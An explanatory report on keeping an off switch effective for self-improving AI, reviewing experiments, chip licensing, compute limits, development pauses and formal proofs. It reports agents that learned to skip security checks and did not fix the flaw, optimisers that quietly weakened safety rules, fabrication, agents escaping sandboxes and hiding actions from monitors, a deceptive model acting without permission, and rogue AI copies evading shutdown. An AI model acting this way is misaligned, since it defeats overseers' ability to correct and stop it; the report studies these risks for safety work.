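The first section described an experiment from *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) in which a self-rewriting agent learned to skip a security check. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed how someone could tamper with a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. The altered compiler would add a hidden weakness to other programs. It would also add the alteration again whenever anyone used it to compile the compiler's own clean source code, so nobody could find the tampering by reading the source code.

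Roesner and Kohno asked whether something similar could happen to agents that write their own next versions. They gave three such systems five tasks that an agent could pass only by skipping the check that a website is what it claims to be. After several generations, they tested the agents three times on each of ten ordinary tasks where skipping the check was unnecessary and unsafe. They then let the agents keep evolving on other sets of tasks and tested them again. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30.

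| System | After the harmful tasks | After further clean tasks | After general security tasks | After tasks aimed at this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Agents that had evolved only on clean tasks produced no insecure solutions. Among the agents with a zero in the last column, only Hyperagents had deleted the bad instruction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent had kept a milder form of it that could still affect later versions.

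The fault persisted because code that skips the check works perfectly well with an honest website, so versions without the fault scored no higher on the clean tasks. A missing stop routine would likewise leave scores unchanged on every task during which nobody presses the button, so ordinary work would not restore the routine, however many generations passed. The tasks in the last column worked because the researchers knew about the fault and wrote tests that penalised it.

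Review by other AI systems didn't prevent the problem either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's committee of three AI reviewers let the instruction through. In one run, the agent doing the rewriting called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in. When the researchers added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems, it approved the change in the first generation but objected in the second, after which the agent's solutions were safe.

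This bears on the dispute between Christiano and his critics. The system noticed its own flaw, as Christiano would expect, but didn't repair it, because the flaw raised its score. This is only a limited test of his argument, since these agents were trying to do well on tasks, not to remain correctable.

The results also varied. Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions before the attack worked, because the original ones discouraged improvements that help only with particular tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make insecure code the default in that system but made it the default in the other two. Another model wrote an insecure tool and then never used it. What a successor inherits therefore depends on the model and on how the designers set up the improvement process.

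#### What the tests don't measure

In *SEIS* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that runs a language model to make it faster. An early version matched the original model's probabilities on every multiple-choice question but gave worse answers when it had to write them out. Some later versions saved time by computing outputs for only part of the model's vocabulary. But when the researchers added checks that exposed a fault that made the software hang, an agent found the fault and fixed it. The system repaired itself in this case because the fault now affected a test it was trying to pass.

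An update can undermine a safety rule without changing its wording, so comparing the wording before and after isn't enough. In *Masked Erosion* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its success rate. In all three runs, the final version kept its rules about passwords word for word, but in two of them the optimiser had rewritten a template for notes to include an instruction to log in with stored passwords whenever needed. The agents did no harm with the model used, and three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, an update could leave "stop when told to" untouched and change the instructions around it so that the agent rarely checks for a stop command.

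A laboratory can test every update for safety and reject those that fail. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) compared this with accepting updates based only on their usefulness. The researchers replayed 140 attacks against personal assistants before and after two kinds of update. The table shows how many attacks led the assistants to break their rules.

| Model | Original version | Updates accepted for usefulness | Updates also tested for safety |
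|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 1 and 12 | 1 and 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 39 and 55 | 21 and 21 |

The safety test prevented nearly all of the damage, but for Qwen it did so by rejecting the updates and keeping the original version, which still broke its rules in 21 cases. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the test reduced the chance of loss and left the chance of repair at zero. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) finds more generally that falling back on the current version after rejecting an update can preserve a fault that testers have already found.

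A version can also become unsafe without changing. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* gives the example of an agent that checks for permission before every protected action. If the service later lets people pass their permission on to others, the agent's check may not detect that someone further up the chain has withdrawn it. An off switch could fail in a similar way if a laboratory moved its stop commands to a new server and an inherited routine kept checking the old one.

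#### Drift over many cycles

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *SAHOO*, published in March. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, improve its work on 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles each while their software monitored it for drift. Their drift index combines changes in the meaning, statistical pattern, structure and vocabulary of the model's output, with most weight on meaning. The software was supposed to stop a run if the index passed 0.44 or the model broke all its rules in one cycle.

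| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model never broke the rules for coding and mathematics, many of which a program can check exactly, such as whether code is valid. All 170 violations were of the rules on truthfulness, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. If this pattern holds more widely, a laboratory may find it fairly easy to keep a stop routine in the code of successive versions, but much harder to keep those versions disposed to leave it alone.

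These results warrant caution. The software ended runs that drifted too far, so average drift stayed below the limit partly by design. Sahoo and colleagues also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within the limit of 20 cycles, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Their total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 20 per task, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that ended runs once they had settled. And because the cycles ran separately on each task, the results provide little evidence about a chain of systems that build one another.

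Systems that revise their own method of improvement come closest to such a chain. Pu and colleagues examined six such systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and found the imbalance described in the first section between evidence about ability and evidence about constraints. Even the evidence about ability is often weak. They cite a review of 26 studies that claimed to improve a method of improvement. Only four of those studies compared the old and new methods from the same starting point and with the same budget.

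Pu and colleagues recommend a stricter standard that passes a series of versions only if every essential requirement holds at every check. If a version in the middle leaks private data, the whole series fails, even if the first and last versions are sound. They also want researchers to test stopping again after a system has used its revised method, and to check that a stop reaches the system's memory, tools, permissions and queued actions.

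Researchers could investigate the dispute about repair more directly with existing agents. They could delete the stop routine from one generation, tell the agents that people want to be able to stop them, and count how many later generations restore the routine when doing so doesn't raise their test scores.

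## Limits on power, chips and computing, and stops between generations

A successor that has lost its stop routine still needs electricity and chips to run, however capable it is. Safeguards that control these from outside the system are appealing because they don't depend on its goals or on what it inherited from earlier versions.

External limits on power, chips and computing help mainly when a system resists shutdown or its successors no longer have the off switch. People still have to notice trouble and judge it correctly, and the limits have to cover every machine the system could use. Better algorithms and extra copies make full coverage harder over time.

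### Where people can intervene

| Point of intervention | What people can stop there | What keeps going or survives |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Everything in a building | Copies elsewhere and model files on disk |
| Data centre | Particular jobs, users or network links | Copies in other people's data centres |
| Chip | All work on that chip, wherever it is | Chips without the mechanism |
| Training run | A new or improved model | Models that already exist |

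Cutting the power is a crude way to stop an AI system. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators for grid failures, so an operator has to disable those too. A power cut also stops every other customer's work in the building, and it doesn't erase the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. Anyone with another copy of the weights can start the model again elsewhere.

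Data centre staff can be more selective. OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Most of the delay comes before the order, though. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for raising an alert once monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

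If every step works, the run stops about an hour after the monitors detect the problem, compared with the nine days OpenAI needed in July. The rule also settles in advance what staff should do when they are unsure, so they are somewhat less reluctant to stop an expensive run. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers, and it helps only with activity the monitors can see. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

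In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rated how ready such measures are. They saw no technological obstacle to regular inspections or to controls at data centres, such as kill switches for chips. They gave their lowest rating to controls built into the chips themselves, which they thought lacked even working prototypes.

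### Chips that need permission to keep running

An ordinary off switch fails if the stop signal doesn't reach the chip. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send a signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. A default-off chip avoids this problem because it stops by itself unless people keep renewing its permission to run.

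*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version of chip licensing in which each licence is a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations. When the chip has used them up, it shuts down or slows down until its owner gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a pause button for governments, which could halt large training runs by refusing to renew licences, even for chips sold years earlier.

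The quickest way to add licensing to chips is through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they had certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 seems to have. Someone with expensive equipment might still bypass the licensing on a single chip, but doing this reliably to thousands would be hard.

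Petrie's later design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in every new chip. Each works independently:

1. When the chip is turned on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
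5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops doing some essential job, such as routing data.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, and the chip holds no secret for a thief to extract. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

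The weak points are mostly outside the chip. Someone who steals the secret key can issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. A saboteur at the factory could add a hidden way to bypass the blocks. A network failure could also stop chips that should be running, so Petrie suggests making licences last several days.

Refusing to renew a licence stops the chips only when the current licence runs out. Suppose licences last a week and the issuer decides to stop a laboratory just after renewing them. If the AI system's capability doubles every week, it will double before the chips stop. With one-day licences it would grow by about 10%, but any network fault lasting a day would stop every chip. Each licence also allows a set number of operations instead of hours, so a laboratory could make it last twice as long by running its chips at half speed.

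Default-off design works well when the operator is absent or something is blocking the stop signal. It helps much less when nobody has noticed a problem, because the issuer will keep renewing the licence. Under this design, a system trying to keep running would need to obtain the next licence, by stealing the key or persuading the people who use it, rather than prevent a shutdown. Petrie leaves open how those people should decide.

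### What the United States is about to require

The closest thing to these proposals in current legislation is the US Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would not affect chips that stay in the United States. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (2026), the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass.

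Under the act, officials could find out where a diverted chip was but couldn't disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who once designed chips and a cosponsor of the act, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose next year that advanced chips must have a licence to operate and must verify it before they can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

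The chip industry's trade association called even the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, claims that prototypes already work on H100 chips. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. Location tracking has therefore advanced considerably since Barnett and colleagues gave it their lowest rating in July 2025. Licences that can stop a chip are still only a proposal.

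Even if a law required locks on new chips tomorrow, it would take years to have its full effect, because the chips already in use would not have them. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had a lock, the old chips would provide only a tenth of total computing power by then. But they could still do everything they can do today, and a good deal more with better algorithms.

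### How a fixed limit on compute loses its force

Regulators like to set limits on the number of operations in a training run, because they can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's main law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. These thresholds stay fixed while researchers find ways to get the same result with fewer operations.

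Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a government prohibits runs of that size.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

Published estimates from Anson Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI and MIRI span this range. MIRI's 60-fold figure concerns how quickly later developers match an existing result, which is easier than achieving it first. Estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, and partly because they depend on which models and tests researchers compare. If a regulator planned for the lowest rate, a limit meant to last four years could lose most of its value in one year.

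The government could keep lowering the limit. At a sixfold yearly gain, it would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Each cut would apply the limit to more companies and universities, most of them doing nothing dangerous, and make violations harder to detect. If self-improving AI systems made research on algorithms ten times as fast, a threefold gain that used to take a year would come every five weeks, and a legislature can't revise a law that often.

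Some improvements involve little or no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting the software around an unchanged model, so no limit on training runs would have affected it. Barnett and colleagues treat training models, refining them afterward and running the finished versions as separate activities that a government might need to restrict.

### Copies that no switch reaches

Running a model takes much less computing than training it. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 100,000 chips, and the finished model runs on 16. The laboratory could run 6,250 copies on the same chips, and a thief who took the weights would need only 16 chips to run one.

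Even a very reliable off switch can miss a copy when an AI system has many. If an operator tries to stop 1,000 copies and each attempt independently has a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of stopping them all is about 37%. If one remaining copy could find new machines and the number of copies doubled every day, there would be more than 1,000 again in ten days.

Some developers publish their models' weights. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, the Greek news site Liberal.gr quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that nobody can recall weights once they are out. A developer can stop offering an open-weight model but can't stop others from running it or using it to build another. Licensed chips would help only if the model were too large to run well on unlicensed ones, and more efficient methods let smaller models reach the same ability.

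In the best case Barnett and colleagues describe, a rogue AI, meaning one that runs outside its developers' control, has reached only a few data centres, which people can find and switch off. In the worst, it runs on huge numbers of home computers, and the researchers aren't sure that anyone could shut it down. For the worst case, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and launching cyberattacks on the infected machines.

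In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to produce an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI systems to hunt the rogue one. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these is reliable, and all are hard to carry out and risk catastrophic damage to everything else.

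An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to stop the AI system would also disable hospitals and water pumps, and some shielded machines might survive it. Cutting the internet would isolate the system's copies but leave them running, and it would make it much harder for people to coordinate a response. An AI built to hunt the system down would have to be as capable as its target and also stay under control, and people who could build one might not have lost control of the first system.

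A government would also have to work out who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It reports that identifying the attacker was a central need for the international response. Cutting off a foreign data centre looks like an act of war if the attack came from somewhere else.

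People may also hesitate to shut the machines down because they depend on them. Newsroom America reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026, which was not caused by an attack, forced traders to do business by phone and fax. A halt to most AI chips would affect far more than office software. Governments would probably exempt chips that serve hospitals or the power grid from sudden shutdown, which would make those chips the best place for a rogue system to hide.

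### Approval before each new generation

The wide spread of an AI system and people's dependence on it are both much easier to prevent than to reverse, which is a reason to stop earlier. Under a rule of approval between generations, neither people nor AI systems may train a successor until people have examined the current system and agreed to proceed. This lets people decide while the system is not changing, whereas an emergency stop requires them to react quickly while it may still be improving.

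Stopping for approval between generations also limits the speed of the whole process. If every approval takes at least a week, so does every generation, and generation times can't shrink towards zero. By Ord's theorem, capability then can't approach a vertical asymptote.

A review of fixed length slows research more when generations are shorter. A two-week review makes the cycle 23% longer after a 60-day generation, but eight times as long after a two-day generation. A laboratory would therefore be most tempted to shorten its reviews when its systems were improving fastest.

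The rule also needs a definition of a new generation. If it covered only large training runs, a laboratory could greatly improve its model through small changes that nobody had to approve. Fifty changes that each raise capability by 5% would together multiply it by more than 11. A stricter rule might require approval for any change to the model's weights or to the procedure that improves it, but reviewers would then have hundreds of changes to examine and might start approving them without much thought.

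In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those nuclear operators write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

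The guidelines include records that nobody can alter afterwards and an alarm that automatically pauses a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). They also ask developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by staff or customers.

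OpenAI filled part of that gap in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research, use by its own employees and use by outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The review before internal use comes closest to approval between generations, since that is when a model can start doing the everyday work of building its successor. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees the process, but the company writes the rules, carries out the reviews and would lose out from a refusal.

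### What the pauses of 2026 show

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time and resumed each only once it was safe. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It acknowledged the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

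A month later OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the agents had escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, although it found no easy route that also hid them from its monitors. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

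These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop its own training runs and use the time well. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if the problem took longer to fix, because nobody knows whether OpenAI would have waited 11 months instead of 11 days.

It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But the company hopes to train future models from the same base, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Cancelling the release protected customers but did not prevent the company from developing successors. The next model may have the same faults if they came from the base rather than from the later training.

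A company that pauses alone also gives its competitors a lead, which is larger when progress is faster. If capability doubles every 120 days, a rival that keeps working through an 11-day pause is about 7% ahead by the end, but if capability doubles every week, the rival is about three times as capable. A company that can pause now without falling far behind might be unable to do so later, when it would have more reason to pause.

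Partly for this reason, Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was honest about the pressure companies face, but the change makes a pause least likely in a close race. The company still took smaller steps on its own, and in August it paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

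In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, but neither company promised to stop if the other did.

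Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's cancelled release by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. A company gives up less with a conditional promise than an unconditional one, since the promise lapses if others don't cooperate. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body in early 2027.

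OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity would avoid the main weakness of compute limits, because a model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity, however little computing its training took. But OpenAI hasn't said where the thresholds should be or what would count as passing.

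### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to have an off switch. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duties apply to particular uses of AI, so they may not cover a model that does research inside a laboratory.

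California nearly went further with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The requirement would have covered only copies the developer controlled, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

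California's later law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an off switch. Under EU law, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine them if they refuse. That could take a model off the European market, but the developer could keep running it elsewhere. Neither law makes a developer get approval before training a successor.

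### An international ability to halt

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, whether or not they yet want to use them. They think leaders may not act until AI has done serious harm. By then it would be too late to start locating the chips, and tracking them gets harder every year as more are sold.

The researchers discuss several plans. In one, meant for a late emergency, governments would first deal with the immediate danger and then shut off chips or allow only work that inspectors have verified. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a treaty to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which would require licences for large training runs and ban AI systems that improve themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies instead on deterrence, in which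 states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects.

Barnett and colleagues also propose a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and these factories are huge, expensive and fragile, so rival governments could easily check whether production had stopped. Inspectors wouldn't have to look at anyone's code. The researchers think the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research.

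That seems optimistic given how fast algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, today's chips could do as much in ten years as 59,000 times as many chips can do now. Progress would probably slow, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but it would have to slow a great deal for the delay to last decades. A freeze on chips might therefore have to come with limits on research, which have much greater drawbacks. The measures that Barnett and colleagues list include banning some lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers, tracking key researchers' locations, and possibly restricting the sale of gaming hardware.

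Secrecy also makes a halt hard to verify. A government that agreed to one would want to know that others weren't continuing in a hidden data centre, but the inspections needed to find out could expose commercial and military secrets. Location tracking helps with registered chips, but anyone breaking the agreement would use unregistered ones.

The most serious objection is that whoever can switch off the world's AI chips has enormous power over everyone who depends on them. A government might use the licences against a rival's economy or withhold them from its critics at home. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development, but they think waiting would make the eventual controls more intrusive.

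Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue licences. This would spread this power, but the number of signatures required also determines how easy it is to stop the chips. Suppose five countries each hold a key. If all five must sign, any one of them can halt every chip by refusing, and can use that threat to blackmail the others. If three signatures are enough, no country can halt the chips alone, and they keep running even if two keys are lost. But a country that sees a real danger must persuade two others to withhold their signatures before the licences run out.

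## Safeguards that rest on mathematical proof

A chip that stops without a valid licence is only as reliable as the circuit that checks the licence. If that circuit has a flaw, a system that is better than people at finding flaws may find it first. Tests can't rule out such a flaw because engineers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. If engineers prove that a program never accepts an unsigned licence, no attacker, however intelligent, can get one past it as long as the machine runs the program as written.

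### Finding a proof and checking one

Proofs are often very hard to find but easy to check. Factoring is a simple example. Suppose you want two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. If you try the primes in order, the first that works is 83, the 23rd prime. But if somebody tells you that 8,051 is 83 × 97, you can check it with one multiplication. For a number with several hundred digits, the search can be too hard for any existing computer, while the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second. You also don't need to trust whoever gave you the factors, because you would catch a wrong pair when you multiplied them, although a dishonest source could still withhold the right pair.

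A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language, where each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checker program verifies the proof by confirming each step in order. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a checker for one such language, Metamath, takes only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI systems write a program and the proof that it is safe, but never the checker. People then need to understand only the checker and the statement that was proved, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

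The search for a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length. If every step offers two choices, a 40-step proof is one of about a trillion candidates (2⁴⁰). Correctly guessing the statement halfway along replaces that search with two searches of about a million candidates each (2²⁰). Good programmers already reason this way, one component at a time, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to learn to do the same.

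### From provable safety to guaranteed bounds

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only *proof-carrying code*, a 1990s idea in which software comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Producing such code involves discovering a method, specifying what the program must do, writing the program and proving that it meets the specification. Under their proposal, AI systems would do most of this work, but humans would remain responsible for the specification, with AI help.

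They also argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control of a superhuman system. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that, because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find.

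That argument is about whether a proof exists, but researchers know only whether anyone has found one. Even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them one by one. A much shorter proof may or may not exist. A system could therefore be safe even if nobody ever proves it, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

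Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader programme with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

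The guarantee can be a proof that something never happens, or an upper limit on how likely it is. One example is a data centre that must not run unauthorised jobs. The world model covers the machines, the customers and the ways jobs can reach the processors. The specification includes any legal caps on computing. The verifier has to show that the software assigning the jobs stays within those rules.

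Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Ordinary tests rank low, even when software generates them, because nobody knows how much they have missed. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory over trial and error, but an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for mistakes in the engineers' calculations.

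### Machine-written proofs in 2025 and 2026

The main obstacle to such proofs has been the amount of work they take. The core of the seL4 operating system has about 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took roughly 20 person-years, or about 435 lines per person per year. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) says verified software is rare in everyday use because it requires this kind of expert effort.

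AI systems are now taking over much of the search for proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI could prove 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that an AI system working autonomously found a new bound on a longstanding problem about a zeta function, a tool for studying prime numbers. The result has a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and outside experts have reviewed the result.

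This is strong evidence that machines can find difficult proofs. Anyone with the checker can confirm a Lean proof without trusting the AI system or its developer, whereas experts have to read an ordinary proof themselves and may miss errors. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. That step is usually harder for software, because engineers often start with a vaguer idea of what they want to prove than mathematicians do.

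*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* also lists two larger sets of machine-produced proofs, a verified library of 91,000 lines on the gaps between primes and a collection of 986,000 lines on economics. It argues that machine checking, long an expensive extra, has become essential for using code that AI systems write so quickly. If that is right, laboratories will have a commercial reason to adopt proofs, which they lack for most of the safeguards in earlier sections.

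The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans for the same reason. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first led, was about to choose a team to develop the machine learning it needed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection because it expected many of the abilities required to arrive soon "by default". Under its new director, Nora Ammann, the programme has moved towards applications, with cybersecurity and microelectronics likely to come first, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

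This aim is narrower than modelling an AI system's effects on the world, and probably more achievable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance and likewise predicts that verification will secure many vulnerable components but not remove every risk.

### What no checker can do

Some researchers think that the whole approach runs into a limit in the theory of computation. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that nobody can write a program that decides whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. It goes roughly like this:

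1. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker, which examines any program and always reports correctly whether it will do harm.
2. Take any program *T* that runs in isolation, so that it can't harm anyone itself.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program does harm if *T* finishes and no harm if *T* runs forever.
5. The checker's report on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* ever finishes.

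Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program *T*, whether *T* will eventually finish running. Suppose a new program simulates *T* and harms someone only if *T* finishes. A checker that could always predict harm would then reveal whether *T* finishes, so no such checker can exist. The same proof works if the new program ignores a stop command instead of harming someone, so no checker can tell, for every possible AI system, whether it will ever ignore its off switch.

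Nayebi proved a similar result for AI agents. His ranked objectives protect people only while a system keeps those objectives, so he asked what an inspector could establish after an attacker had rewritten the system. He showed that no program can decide, for every rewritten agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions for corrigibility. The same limit applies to the current methods he considered for using AI to oversee stronger AI, including debate. A laboratory would have the same problem without any attacker if its system had redesigned itself in unknown ways.

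Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* concludes from results like these that people should give up on complete control, meaning predicting everything a system does and keeping it safe in every situation. The paper still recommends formal verification as a partial check. An off switch requires much less than complete control, because an operator can cut a program's power without knowing what it would have done next.

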